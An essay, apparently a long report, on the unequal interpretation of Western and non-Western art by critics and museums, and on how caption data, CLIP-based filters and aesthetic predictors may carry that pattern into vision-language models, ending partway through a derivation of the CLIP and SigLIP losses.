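Rasheed Araeen, an artist born in Karachi who moved to London in the 1960s, made geometric sculpture and considered himself a modern artist. In his 1987 essay "From Primitivism to Ethnic Arts", he argued that British institutions were continuing primitivism under a new name, with people whom the word "primitive" had never fitted. In his view, they supported artists of African and Asian descent in expressing their heritage but reserved the history of modern art for white artists. Chambers describes in *The Marginalisation of Black Art* how the art establishment promoted "a previously unknown type of creativity" called Ethnic Art and appointed Ethnic Arts Officers to look after it.

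Araeen responded with *The Other Story*, an exhibition of Afro-Asian artists in post-war Britain that he curated at London's Hayward Gallery in 1989. Bryce (1990) writes in *History Lessons* that Araeen wanted the artists to engage with and question the dominant art practice, and had no interest in "some mythical black aesthetic". She found most of the reviewers extraordinarily patronising.

Rasheed Araeen took part in *Magiciens de la terre*, a 1989 Paris exhibition of about a hundred artists, half of them Western and half non-Western. In his editorial for *Third Text*, he objected to how the exhibition's director, Jean-Hubert Martin, had chosen them. Martin took Western artists from the avant-garde, but in India his team went to villages and bypassed the institutions of modern art. Martin had spoken of Western culture "contaminating" the Third World, though the exhibition plan did allow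 for non-Western artists with Western-style training.

A label for Bowa Devi, a folk painter from Bihar who took part, would rightly mention the tradition she worked in. A visitor could read a room of such labels, all accurate, and conclude that Indian art is folk art. Comparing descriptions work by work would not reveal this problem, because it comes from the choice of works.

### The dispute over "Primitivism"

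The largest argument about these habits began in September 1984, when the Museum of Modern Art in New York (MoMA) opened *"Primitivism" in 20th Century Art*. William Rubin organised the exhibition with the art historian Kirk Varnedoe, and they showed about 150 modern works alongside more than 200 objects from Africa, Oceania and North America. MoMA's 1984 press release defines primitivism as the Western response to tribal cultures in the work and thought of modern artists. MoMA therefore used "primitivism" for the work of artists such as Picasso and "tribal" for the carvings shown with it.

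Many of the pairings concerned influence. Picasso owned a Grebo mask from West Africa with eyes that stick out as cylinders. Rubin argued that these eyes had shown Picasso how to represent the hole of a guitar as a projecting tube in his *Guitar* of 1912. Grey Art Gallery's *Museums, Colonial Legacies, and Contemporary Art, Part 2* (2020) mentions another pair, a bronze head by Matisse and a seated Bambara figure that he owned.

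The New York Times critic admired the show, but Thomas McEvilley, a classicist who wrote for the magazine Artforum, attacked it that November. According to Gallery 98's *"Primitivism" in 20th Century Art*, he began by noting that the tribal works were shown without dates, context or meaning. Visitors could see that a mask resembled a modern sculpture but could not learn what its maker had wanted it to do. McEvilley argued that looking alike is no evidence of a shared purpose. In his view, the museum had used other people's objects to make its own idea of modern art look like a universal truth.

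Rubin and Varnedoe replied in long letters to the magazine. They mainly argued that the exhibition was about Western artists, most of whom had not known what the objects were for, and that it followed those artists' interests. *Return of the Native*, a favourable review in Time, supported their account of the artists, observing that neither Picasso nor his contemporaries cared much about the works' social background or religious meaning.

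This defence works for the part of the show on the history of influence, but not for the section called "Affinities". MoMA described the pairs in that section as demonstrating common features "independent of direct influences". If no modern artist had responded to an object, the exhibition could not be recording a Western response to it. The curators were making a claim about the object itself, so they needed to know what it was.

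*The "Primitive" Unconscious of Modern Art* (Foster, 1985) describes how curators paired a painted wooden figure from Oceania with a 1961 target painting by the American abstract artist Kenneth Noland. Both have circles, but Noland's work belongs to a kind of painting that deliberately avoids the human figure. Drawing on Clifford, Foster also notes that the works in some pairs had little in common except that neither looked like Western realism.

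Foster was a hostile critic, but he thought the demand for context was often too easy, since art museums routinely remove objects from their context. He credited the show with demolishing the racist idea that tribal art was an early stage of human evolution. He also pointed out that the modern works had lost their context, so the curators treated both sides alike in that respect. They favored modern art by leaving out the tribal objects' dates, which placed those objects in a vague past, and by using modern art to set the terms of every comparison.

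The curators in this dispute praised African art for its form and said too little about the people who made it. People sometimes remember them as reducing the art to ethnicity, which is nearly the opposite of what they did.

### Praise for form alone

The English critic Roger Fry had made that kind of argument in a 1920 essay, "Negro Sculpture". He wrote that African carvers had "complete plastic freedom", meaning that they thought in three dimensions, whereas European sculptors tended to build a figure out of flat views. He ranked some of the carvings above anything English sculptors had made, even in the Middle Ages, but said little about who carved them or why. Towards the end he asked why people who produced such artists had failed to produce what he called a culture, and answered that they lacked the critical sense to compare and classify.

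MoMA took a similar approach in its 1935 exhibition *African Negro Art*. James Johnson Sweeney, quoted by Foster, complained there that the art received too much historical and ethnographic attention and wrote, "It is as sculpture we should approach it." He had reason to object, because museums had used such objects as trophies of evolution and then as scientific evidence, and looking at them as sculpture at least credited their makers with skill.

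Formalism, the view that form is what matters in art, can also be defended as fair, because Fry applied it to European art too. He thought the subject of a European painting, such as Cézanne's apples, mattered less than its design. But ignoring context limited his readers' understanding of African art more than of European art. They already knew what an altarpiece was for or could easily find out, but few of them could have learned what a Fang reliquary figure from Gabon was guarding.

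A work can also lose its politics through what Monika Siebert calls "multicultural misrecognition" in *Indians Playing Indian*, her book on contemporary Indigenous art in North America. People replace the idea of Indigenous nations, which can have treaties and claims to land, with that of Indigenous cultures, whose customs everyone else can celebrate. A critic who presents a work about a broken treaty as an expression of heritage gives it an ethnic reading and removes its political meaning. Ethnic and political readings, the two halves of the interpretive asymmetry, can therefore work against each other, and a model might show more of one because it shows less of the other.

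### Jameson and national allegory

The strongest statement of the political half came from an admirer of the works in question. Fredric Jameson, an American Marxist critic, published "Third-World Literature in the Era of Multinational Capitalism" in 1986. He argued that all third-world texts are necessarily allegorical, and that people should read them as national allegories, in which one person's story is also the story of an embattled society. The argument runs roughly as follows:

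1. The first world is capitalist and the second is socialist. The third world consists of countries that have experienced colonialism or imperialism.
2. Capitalism in the West separated private life from public life, so Western readers keep sex and the unconscious apart from class and politics. In a novel, politics seems to them an intrusion.
3. Third-world societies did not divide life in the same way, and they were struggling against Western economic and cultural power.
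4. So even a story about illness or desire in such a society is also about the condition of the nation.

One of Jameson's examples is Lu Xun's "Diary of a Madman" (1918), in which a man becomes convinced that his neighbours and family intend to eat him. Jameson reads this as a picture of China devouring its own people. Another is *Xala*, by the Senegalese writer Ousmane Sembène, about a rich businessman who becomes impotent when he takes a third wife. Jameson reads his impotence as also representing a new ruling class that produces nothing.

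He meant this as praise. He wanted American universities to teach more of these books, and thought comfortable Western readers had lost a connection between private and public life that third-world writers still had. He believed Western books had national allegories too, but that these were usually unconscious and critics had to uncover them, whereas in third-world books they were open. He mentioned the Spanish novelist Benito Pérez Galdós as a European whose allegories were unusually visible.

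### Ahmad's answer

Aijaz Ahmad, a Marxist critic who also worked on Urdu literature, replied in 1987. He had thought of Jameson as a comrade and was dismayed that the essay made him a representative of another civilisation.

Ahmad objected first to Jameson's definitions, which classify the first and second worlds by their economic systems but the third by its experience of colonial rule. If colonial rule is all that third-world societies have in common, it is unsurprising that Jameson finds only one subject in their literature, the nation. Ahmad saw a single world, in which the conflict between capital and labour crosses every border, and he denied that "third-world literature" was a coherent object for a theory.

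Ahmad then offered Urdu novels as counterexamples. Urdu writers produced many in the last decade or so of British rule in India, when one would most expect national allegory, but he could not think of one that was directly or exclusively about colonialism. They wrote about landowners, moneylenders, family life and the position of women. Jameson could not have known most of this work, because little of it existed in English. He had generalised from the few books that reached American universities.

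Ahmad also argued that a Western novel, Ralph Ellison's *Invisible Man*, connects a Black American's private life to a public situation as openly as anything by Sembène. The public situation can be that of a class, a caste, a religious community or a village, not only a nation. If Jameson replied that an Urdu novel about a family isn't really a third-world text because it contains no national allegory, his claim would be true by definition, and we would learn nothing about literature from it.

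In a brief response, Jameson said he had wanted to show what American literary culture had lost. That explains his emphasis, but Ahmad's examples still refute the claim that all third-world texts are national allegories. They do not refute the weaker claim that national allegory is more common in some literatures than in others. Reading particular works as national allegories also remains reasonable. Lu Xun wrote that he gave up medicine for literature because he thought China's spirit needed treatment more urgently than its people's bodies, which supports reading his story of the madman as a story about China.

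Both men were writing about books, but the argument easily applies to pictures too. A critic who followed Jameson's rule would interpret a Lagos still life as being about the condition of Nigeria, but could still see only light and texture in a Dutch one. He might do so out of sympathy, so political readings of non-Western art are not necessarily a sign of contempt.

### Telling reduction from accurate context

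Many works are political, and many artists make work about where they come from, so an ethnic or political reading can be appropriate. The fault is in treating Western and non-Western art differently when the works do not warrant it.

Applying this criterion requires two works that are similar in subject and purpose, with similar amounts of information about both. The critic asks the same questions about each: who made it, for whom and on what occasion, how it looks, and what the artist said about it. The answers will explain some differences between the descriptions. If only one artist belonged to a political party, for example, a critic may fairly mention politics more often for that artist. A difference is a reduction if it follows only from the artists' origins.

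People can disagree about what counts as a warrant. An artist's statement is good evidence, but artists under censorship may deny a political meaning they intended, and others may claim one to please a funder. Sometimes we know the name and intentions of only one of the artists being compared. If a label gives only "Yoruba", a critic who writes about the Yoruba is doing the best she can with the record. The unequal treatment happened earlier, when somebody failed to write down the artist's name.

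The criterion detects unequal treatment but does not test whether a description is accurate. Two descriptions can be equally poor, as they were for some of the pairs at MoMA. The criterion also cannot detect the fault that Araeen saw in Paris, where the organisers had chosen the works unequally before anyone described them.

### *Guernica* and *Sabra and Shatila Massacre*

Picasso's *Guernica* has a close non-Western counterpart in a work by the Iraqi artist Dia al-Azzawi:

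| | *Guernica* | *Sabra and Shatila Massacre* |
|---|---|---|
| Artist | Pablo Picasso, a Spaniard living in Paris | Dia al-Azzawi, an Iraqi living in London |
| Date | 1937 | 1982–83 |
| Event | German and Italian aircraft bombed a Basque town during the Spanish Civil War | A Lebanese militia killed civilians, many of them Palestinian refugees, in a part of Beirut that Israeli forces had surrounded |
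| Size | About 3.5 by 7.8 metres | About 3 by 7.5 metres |
| Origin | A commission from the Spanish Republic | The artist's own response to the news |

Both artists lived abroad and learned of the killings from a distance. Both filled a surface the size of a wall with broken bodies.

Suppose a critic calls *Guernica* "a timeless protest against the cruelty of war" and Azzawi's work "a powerful expression of Arab identity and the Palestinian struggle". Either description could be defended alone, but together they present Picasso as speaking for humanity and Azzawi as speaking only for Arabs, and nothing in the table explains that difference. The critic could describe both works as protests against the killing of civilians. She could also be more specific about both, and discuss the Spanish Republic's fight for survival as fully as the Palestinians' situation in Lebanon. A good account would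 probably do both and then explain how each artist arranged the bodies.

Equal treatment would still leave some differences between descriptions of the two works. A government at war commissioned *Guernica* and showed it in its pavilion at the Paris world's fair, so there is a stronger case for calling it state propaganda than there is for Azzawi's work. Azzawi had made earlier works about Palestinians, which supports reading this one in terms of their cause. There is much less evidence for reading it in terms of Iraqi identity. Jameson's rule would also be hard to apply, because an Iraqi in London was depicting the deaths of Palestinians in Lebanon, and it isn't obvious which nation the allegory would be about.

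Some writers have called Azzawi's work an Arab *Guernica*. Azzawi knew Picasso's earlier painting, so the comparison is fair. But the adjective is a case of markedness, since nobody calls Picasso's painting a European *Guernica*.

The pair also shows a problem with Boisnard's phrase "universal or purely aesthetic". People call *Guernica* both political and universal, and hardly anyone describes it as purely aesthetic. A test that only classified descriptions as political or aesthetic would score the critic's two sentences the same, even though one is about everybody and the other is about Arabs.

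## How captions and filters bring the pattern into training data

A critic's description of *Guernica* can influence a model only if it is in the model's training data. Dataset builders discard the large majority of web images and their captions, and the rules they use affect which artworks remain and whose words describe them.

### From a web page to a training set

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) describes how two large public datasets were built. One is LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion images paired with text. The other comes from DataComp, an academic benchmark for comparing ways to select such data. Both started from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and collected images that came with alternative text, or alt text. Screen readers read this description aloud to blind visitors, and the datasets use it as the image's caption.

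Many website owners neglect alt text. On the home pages of the million most popular sites, 22.1% of images had none, and 10.9% of those with alt text had useless words such as "blank". Other owners write it mainly to rank higher in search results. If a museum published a careful essay about a mask but gave the photograph the alt text "IMG_2041", only the alt text would go into the dataset.

| Step | What goes in | What drops out | Who chose the rule |
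|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Pages in Common Crawl | Images without alt text | The dataset's builders, though each website's owner decides what the alt text says |
| Cleaning | Image links with alt text | Dead links, duplicates and, depending on the dataset, very short texts or sexual content | LAION and DataComp, each with its own list |
| Similarity filter | About 50 billion pairs for LAION-5B, 12.8 billion for DataComp | Pairs that CLIP scores as a poor match: about 88% for LAION-5B, 70% for DataComp | The same builders, using OpenAI's model |
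| Language filter | The remaining pairs | Captions in languages other than English | Developers who train only on the English part |
| Aesthetic filter | English pairs from LAION-5B | Images with a low predicted score for beauty | Schuhmann |

The similarity filter compares CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the caption and keeps the pair if their cosine similarity is high enough. LAION set the cut-off at 0.3 for an earlier dataset, LAION-400M, and at 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B. DataComp kept the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity. The builders chose these numbers because models trained on the filtered data did well on standard tests, especially ImageNet, which measures how well a model recognises everyday objects and animals.

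OpenAI and Google selected their training data in private. OpenAI has never released the image-caption pairs it used to train CLIP, and Google trained SigLIP on WebLI, its own collection from the web. Of the three models Boisnard tested, outsiders can therefore examine the captions behind only the one trained on LAION's data.

### The caption hypothesis

Boisnard suggests that the difference in interpretation begins in the captions. He thinks that images of African art probably came with text about culture, history or politics, because Western media often discuss such art in terms of colonialism, resistance and identity. He supposes that captions for Western art dealt more often with form and technique. This is a hypothesis to explain his results, and he did not examine the captions.

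The hypothesis fits what critics and museums did long before AI, but it fits his results less well. African masks stood out as political in SigLIP but not in the model trained on LAION's data, although both datasets come from the public web. If Western writers generally gave African art political captions, LAION should contain those captions too. Perhaps Google kept more of them when selecting its data, or SigLIP's training gave them more weight. Language is unlikely to explain the difference, since all three models learned mainly from English captions.

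There seems to be no published count of cultural, political and formal words in the captions of artworks. The nearest evidence comes from captions of images of people. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find the people in that dataset and estimate how a viewer would classify their race or ethnicity, then searched the alt text for 63 words connected with crime. People who looked Middle Eastern appeared with these words about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict, and people who looked Black about one and a half times as often. White and East Asian people appeared with them 22% less often than predicted.

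Captions on the web vary enough with the group pictured for a model to learn the pattern. This pattern does not follow a Western/non-Western divide, because the results for East Asian and white people were identical. Crime reports are also a very different kind of text from gallery labels.

Girrbach and colleagues also listed the topics most closely tied to each group. These included Islam and firearms for Middle Eastern men, Indian religions and cricket for South Asian men, and pregnancy and flowers for white women. They read the generic topics as a sign that white people are the default in the dataset. This looks a lot like markedness, but a vision-language model wrote the descriptions for this part of the study. Some of the pattern may come from that model rather than the people who wrote the web pages.

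### A count that would test it

LAION-400M and DataComp's collection are public, so a researcher could test the hypothesis directly:

1. Choose works that match in kind, period and subject, such as Yoruba and Gothic wood carvings, or portraits by living painters in Lagos and Amsterdam.
2. Find photographs of them in the dataset by comparing images. A search for "African mask" would return only captions that already name the origin.
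3. Count how many captions mention the maker's people or country, how many mention politics, how many mention form or technique, and how many mention a general human theme such as grief.
4. Check a sample by hand. Hong and colleagues found that "white" and "black" in captions mostly described clothes, and "colonial" may well describe an American chest of drawers.
5. Repeat the count before and after each filter.

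If political words were as common for the Gothic carvings as for the Yoruba ones, that would count against the political half of the hypothesis, even if the ethnic half held. A gap in the unfiltered data would suggest that caption writers were the source, and the remedy would be better captions, perhaps from museum records. A gap that appeared only after filtering would be easier to fix, since the developer could change the filter.

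Most captions quite possibly contain only a title, a name and a date, with no interpretation. The hypothesis would then depend on a small number of longer captions, and someone would have to show that those were enough to influence a model.

### What similarity filters remove

Hong and colleagues repeated DataComp's filtering on a sample of 12.8 million image-caption pairs and compared the data before and after. English captions made up 35.5% of the pairs whose language they checked. Of these, 48% passed the filter, compared with 30% of all pairs. By those figures, English rose to about 57% of the filtered data, and about one in five captions in other languages passed. The languages with the next-highest pass rates were mostly Western too, such as Spanish, Dutch and French.

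This is roughly what one would expect from a filter OpenAI had trained on English. Pairs from non-Western country domains also passed less often, but the gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller, and did not always appear, when Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions. When they used CLIP's embeddings to sort faces by race, images in the Black group passed most often and those in the Asian group least often, so the filter did not favour white people in every respect.

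Hong and colleagues use "exclusion amplification" to describe what happens when a group that is already scarce in the raw data loses a larger share of its images during filtering than other groups do. This does not necessarily mean the filter is unfair, because some websites have better alt text than others, and even a perfectly fair filter would keep more of their images.

The filter's effect on art captions remains untested, but it could favour stock phrases. Baule carvers in Ivory Coast make masks that portray particular people. One website might caption such a mask "African tribal mask", and another might name the woman it portrays. CLIP's training data probably contains the first phrase thousands of times and the woman's name never, so the filter could keep the vague caption and discard the informative one. The name of an obscure Dutch merchant would not help his portrait much either,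 so one would have to compare the two kinds of work before concluding that the filter puts non-Western art at a disadvantage.

The filter also affects whose captions remain in the data. Stock-photo agencies and online shops dominated the websites with the highest pass rates. A surviving caption for a mask may therefore come from someone selling wall decorations, who has a commercial reason to write "African" and "tribal" but not to mention looting. Such captions would strengthen the ethnic half of the asymmetry but do little for the political half. Some political captions would remain, because well-known American and British news sites also passed often.

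Hong and colleagues advise against using CLIP to filter future training data. OpenAI had described any deployed use of CLIP as out of scope, yet developers built Stable Diffusion on data that CLIP had filtered. Training the filter on many languages seems not to be enough to preserve cultural diversity. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared data filtered by CLIP, data filtered by a model trained on multilingual web data, and a random English sample of the same size. The CLIP-filtered data gave the best results on standard Western tests, but both filtered sets gave worse results than the random sample on tests of cultural diversity.

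### English-only data

A separate rule, training only on English captions, was standard practice when Pouget, Beyer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it in *No Filter* (2024). They trained SigLIP models on three versions of WebLI: the English pairs alone, pairs in all languages, and those same multilingual pairs with their captions machine-translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion pairs during training, so differences in computing power could not explain the results.

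| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Naming household objects around the world | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Guessing the country of a photograph after 25 examples per country | 23.2% | 37.1% | 36.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

The English-only model misidentified the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral as a basilica in Montreal. It also did worse with objects from poor households. The accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes was 32.5 percentage points with English data and 27.4 with translated worldwide data. Developers had little reason to notice these problems, because the English-only model scored higher on the tests they usually reported, such as ImageNet.

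Pouget and colleagues propose training on worldwide data first and finishing with a short period on English data. This kept the ImageNet score at the level of the English-only model and raised the landmark score from about 44% to 45.5%, a fairly small part of the possible gain. Mixing English and worldwide data equally from the start raised the landmark score to 48.3% and lowered the ImageNet score by less than one point, but it requires training a new model, which takes more than twelve times as much computation as the short final stage.

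These experiments measure whether a model recognises things, not how it interprets art. A model that is better at guessing a picture's country might describe the picture more accurately or tie it more strongly to that country. The rule also affects non-Western countries unequally. It removes captions that Iranians write in Persian but keeps much of what Nigerians write, because English is Nigeria's official language. Admitting more languages would therefore do more for Iranian painting than for Nigerian, although Boisnard's hypothesis is about African art.

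Wang and colleagues later took this remedy further, training models on 100 billion image-text pairs, ten times the size of the largest earlier datasets, without filtering for quality or language. Scores on the usual Western tests barely changed, but one model's accuracy at identifying where photographs of household objects were taken rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. The researchers also raised the share of seven rare languages, including Swahili and Telugu, from 0.8% of the data combined to 1% each. The models got better at the rare languages and lost little in the common ones.

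But the larger dataset did not weaken associations between gender and occupation, and the models still matched about 85% of random images with "male" rather than "female". The difference in how models interpret Western and non-Western art is also an association between pictures and words, so adding more of the web might not remove it either.

In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) dropped the English filter. They matched alt text in each language against a list of concepts from Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary-like database, and thinned out the most common concepts. OpenAI had thinned out common concepts the same way for CLIP, with a limit of 20,000 matches per concept. Under that limit, captions for a concept with two million matches would be sampled at a rate of 1%, while all captions for a rare concept would be kept. *MetaCLIP 2* set a separate limit for each language, so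 that large languages did not determine what counted as rare in small ones. According to the *MetaCLIP 2* slides, the resulting dataset has about 5 billion pairs, some 2 billion of them in English.

Earlier multilingual models had been worse at English than models trained on English alone. Chuang and colleagues found the same at the size of OpenAI's largest CLIP model, but a larger multilingual model reached 81.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.5% for its English-only counterpart. A developer with enough computing power can therefore train on other languages without making the model worse at English. Google's SigLIP 2, also from 2025, however, used data that was 90% English.

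Applied to art, the method would bring in more descriptions by people with local knowledge of the work. It balances how often each concept appears but doesn't change what the captions say about it. If most captions of Yoruba masks were political, the balanced dataset would leave those captions unchanged.

### The aesthetic filter

Some developers also want their image generators to learn from attractive pictures, so Schuhmann built the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small model that uses CLIP's embedding of an image to predict how people would rate it from 1 to 10. LAION published several subsets of its data, from about 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5 to about 625,000 that scored at least 6.5. The earliest versions of Stable Diffusion learned from this collection.

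Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. The museum's departments came out very differently:

| Department | Images | Median score | Images at 6 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 (21%) |
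| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 (8%) |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 (4%) |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 (0.03%) |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 (0.1%) |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 (0.02%) |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor has an "imperial gaze", meaning that its scores reflect white, Western tastes. European paintings did score much higher than African, ancient American and Oceanian art, but this compares paintings with a group made up mostly of objects. The median for European sculpture and decorative arts was only 0.01 higher than for the African, American and Oceanian images. None of those 6,191 images reached a score of 6. At the rate for European sculpture and decorative arts, about two would be expected to, and there would be about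 a one in seven chance that none did. Greek and Roman art, which Western critics have admired for centuries, had the lowest median in the museum. LAION's loosest cut-off, 4.5, would exclude more than half of the Greek and Roman images but less than half of the African, American and Oceanian ones.

The results from WikiArt also suggest that the predictor gives higher scores to realistic pictures. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes scored highest, and abstract paintings lowest. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, 208 scored 6.5 or higher. Only one of Picasso's 762 did, and none of Warhol's or Dalí's. These three artists are more prominent in the Western canon than Cortès, so the filter probably doesn't follow that canon.

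Taylor and colleagues accept that a preference for flat, figurative images may explain part of the gap between departments, but they argue that the high scores of Japanese prints still fit their reading because Western artists have long been fascinated by "eastern" art. That fascination is real, but if both high and low scores for non-Western art are signs of an imperial gaze, it's hard to think of a result that would contradict their reading.

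Other results in the audit are better evidence for their view. All the museum images that scored 6.5 or higher were by Western or Japanese artists. Chinese and Indian paintings are also flat, and many show people or landscapes, but none scored that high. Comparing paintings with paintings and carvings with carvings across cultures would show how much of the gap is not due to medium. Taylor and colleagues also point out that the museum's categories are a problem, because its single department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania is left over from the old idea of "primitive art".

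They traced the predictor's training ratings to three groups of people:

- Members of dpchallenge.com, an English-language photography contest, rated 255,530 photographs, with an average of 210 ratings for each.
- A group of 294 AI enthusiasts rated 146,372 computer-generated images. The 50 most active gave 87.4% of the ratings, and most images got only one.
- Eighteen volunteers rated 26,730 images for LAION, many of them also only once.

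About 60% of the images were therefore photographs, which may be why realistic pictures score so well. According to the notes to the second dataset, its raters were mostly Western and their taste would lean towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. Taylor and colleagues infer that most of the photographers were Western too, based on the site's language and who was online at the time. Schuhmann used his "subjective taste" to decide how to combine the three sets and asked for volunteers to improve the result, but the predictor came into wide use without the improvements.

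The predictor scores images without their captions, so it can remove African carvings from a training set but can't favour a political description of a carving over a formal one. It affects interpretation indirectly, by changing which websites the remaining images come from. In the subset that scored at least 6.5, 25 web domains supplied about 52% of the images, and many were sites where artists and photographers show or sell their own work. A generator trained on that subset would have few museum objects of any origin in its training data.

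Taylor and colleagues recommend measures that describe an image rather than a better universal score for beauty, and they think the existing score should be called photorealism. A developer who needs to discard bad photographs could also rank carvings only against other carvings. Taylor and colleagues add that inclusion in training data does not always benefit artists, since those whose pictures score highly have had their work used to build systems that compete with them.

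### Replacing the captions

If people write poor or lopsided captions, a developer could have a vision-language model write new ones. *Polytropos* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to hesitate. The researchers had five models describe each of 374 objects from the Metropolitan and Getty museums. To see what each description had kept, they had an image generator make a picture from the description alone, and another model guess the culture from the picture.

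The guesses matched the museum's record for 54.6% to 59.1% of the generated pictures, compared with 52.1% of photographs of the real objects, so the objects looked slightly more typical of their culture after a model had described them. Curators' descriptions, which were available for 230 of the objects, produced no such rise. About a third of the curators' descriptions pointed to a particular object, compared with 8% to 13% of the models' descriptions. The models wrote phrases such as "the literati painting tradition" where a curator might have recorded an inscription or a crack.

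The rise is small, and for three of the five models it could be due to chance. GPT-4.1-mini had the largest rise, but it was also the model used to guess the objects' origins, so it may have been good at recognising its own clichés. The overall figures also include European objects, so a description that makes a French vase sound more French adds to the rise without showing that non-Western art is treated differently. Not every error exaggerated an object's origin, since the guessing model often mistook art from the Americas for European work. Still, anyone who replaced alt text with machine captions to get rid of ethnic labels might end up with more of them. Curators' texts would be a safer source where they exist, provided someone checked them for the habits Price and Clifford described.

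Models that write about images have a further source of bias in the text used to train their language model before any images were introduced. In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) built pairs of such models, in which one used a language model trained mostly on English and the other used one trained on English and Chinese. They tested both on several tasks, including predicting which emotion a painting would arouse in English-speaking and in Chinese-speaking viewers. Most of the paintings were Western, so this test measured whose reactions a model predicts, not how it treats non-Western art.

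The model with more Chinese in its early training text was less biased towards Western answers, even when the researchers asked their questions in English. Adding Chinese only later, in the captions that connect pictures to language, did not have the same effect. A developer who corrected the caption of every mask in a dataset would therefore still have to deal with whatever the language model had already learned about African art from essays, catalogues and newspapers.

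## How training turns captions into associations

A matching model such as CLIP starts with random settings, so its first scores are unrelated to which caption belongs to which picture. Training adjusts the settings in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the data. CLIP and SigLIP use different losses, but in the ideal case both lead to the same scores, which depend only on how often captions and images occur together.

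### CLIP's loss

OpenAI first tried training a model to predict the words of each picture's caption. This was slow because people write many different things about similar pictures. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, learning became about four times as efficient when the model only had to work out which caption went with which picture.

Each training step uses a batch of N image-caption pairs. With CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs, there are over a billion ways to combine an image with a caption, and only 32,768 of them are correct. The score for image i and caption j is

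sᵢⱼ = a × cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where xᵢ is the embedding of the image, yⱼ is the embedding of the caption, and a is a positive scale that the model learns during training. In CLIP the scale started at about 14, and OpenAI capped it at 100. The loss is

L(CLIP) = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ ln( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + ln( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

Here exp(s) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power s, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ sums over the batch. For image i, the first fraction is the correct caption's share among all the captions, and for caption i, the second fraction is the correct image's share among all the images. Turning scores into shares this way is called a softmax.

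Suppose a batch has three image-caption pairs, and one image scores 3 with its own caption and 2 and 1 with the others. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, so the correct caption's share is 20.1/30.2, or 0.67, and this image adds −ln 0.67 = 0.41 to the first sum. Training can reduce this amount by raising the correct score or lowering the other two.

### SigLIP's loss

In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) replaced this competition between captions with a yes-or-no question about whether the image and caption in every possible pairing belong together.

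L(SigLIP) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ ln( 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵢⱼ (sᵢⱼ + b))) )

The label zᵢⱼ is 1 for a correct pair and −1 for any other, and b is a learned number that the model adds to every score. The fraction is the sigmoid function, which converts a score into a probability. The sign of b follows the paper's pseudocode, because the printed formula reverses it, which doesn't fit the starting value of −10. With b at −10, the model gives an image and a caption whose embeddings are at right angles a probability of about 1 in 22,000 of belonging together. That is a reasonable first guess when each image has one correct caption among 32,768.

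The main reason for the change was efficiency. Chips can compute SigLIP's loss piece by piece, without comparing each score with all the others in the batch. Zhai and colleagues trained models with each loss on the same English data. The sigmoid loss gave better results with batches smaller than about 32,000 pairs, and the difference shrank as batches grew.

SigLIP is contrastive, as CLIP is. Contrastive learning brings the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart, and SigLIP's loss does both. In a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs, it compares each image with one correct caption and 32,767 wrong ones. Theorists also call it contrastive, as in the titles *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025) and *Analysis of Using Sigmoid Loss for Contrastive Learning* (2024). People sometimes say that SigLIP is not contrastive, perhaps because of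 the habit of calling CLIP's loss "contrastive softmax" and SigLIP's "pairwise sigmoid", as *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does.

The two models can still behave differently. In that paper's tests, one version of CLIP scored the original caption above a copy with an object changed 95.5% of the time, while SigLIP did so 46.6% of the time, which is about chance. The paper suggests that CLIP did better because its loss makes captions compete directly. But the models also learned from different data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. For the same reason, if CLIP and SigLIP disagree about an African mask, the disagreement alone doesn't show which of the two is responsible.

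### What the ideal score measures

Let p(c | i) be the probability that image i comes with caption c, and p(c) the probability of that caption in the dataset as a whole. SigLIP's training presents each image with its own caption, which follows p(c | i), and with ν wrong captions. The wrong captions belong to other images, so they follow p(c). Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, derive the best possible score roughly as follows:

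1. When caption c appears with image i, the probability that it is the correct one is p(c | i) / (p(c | i) + ν p(c)).
2. The loss is lowest when the model's probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + b))), equals that value.
3. Setting the two equal and simplifying gives exp(s + b) = p(c | i) / (ν p(c)).
4. Taking logarithms gives s + b = ln( p(c | i) / p(c) ) − ln ν.

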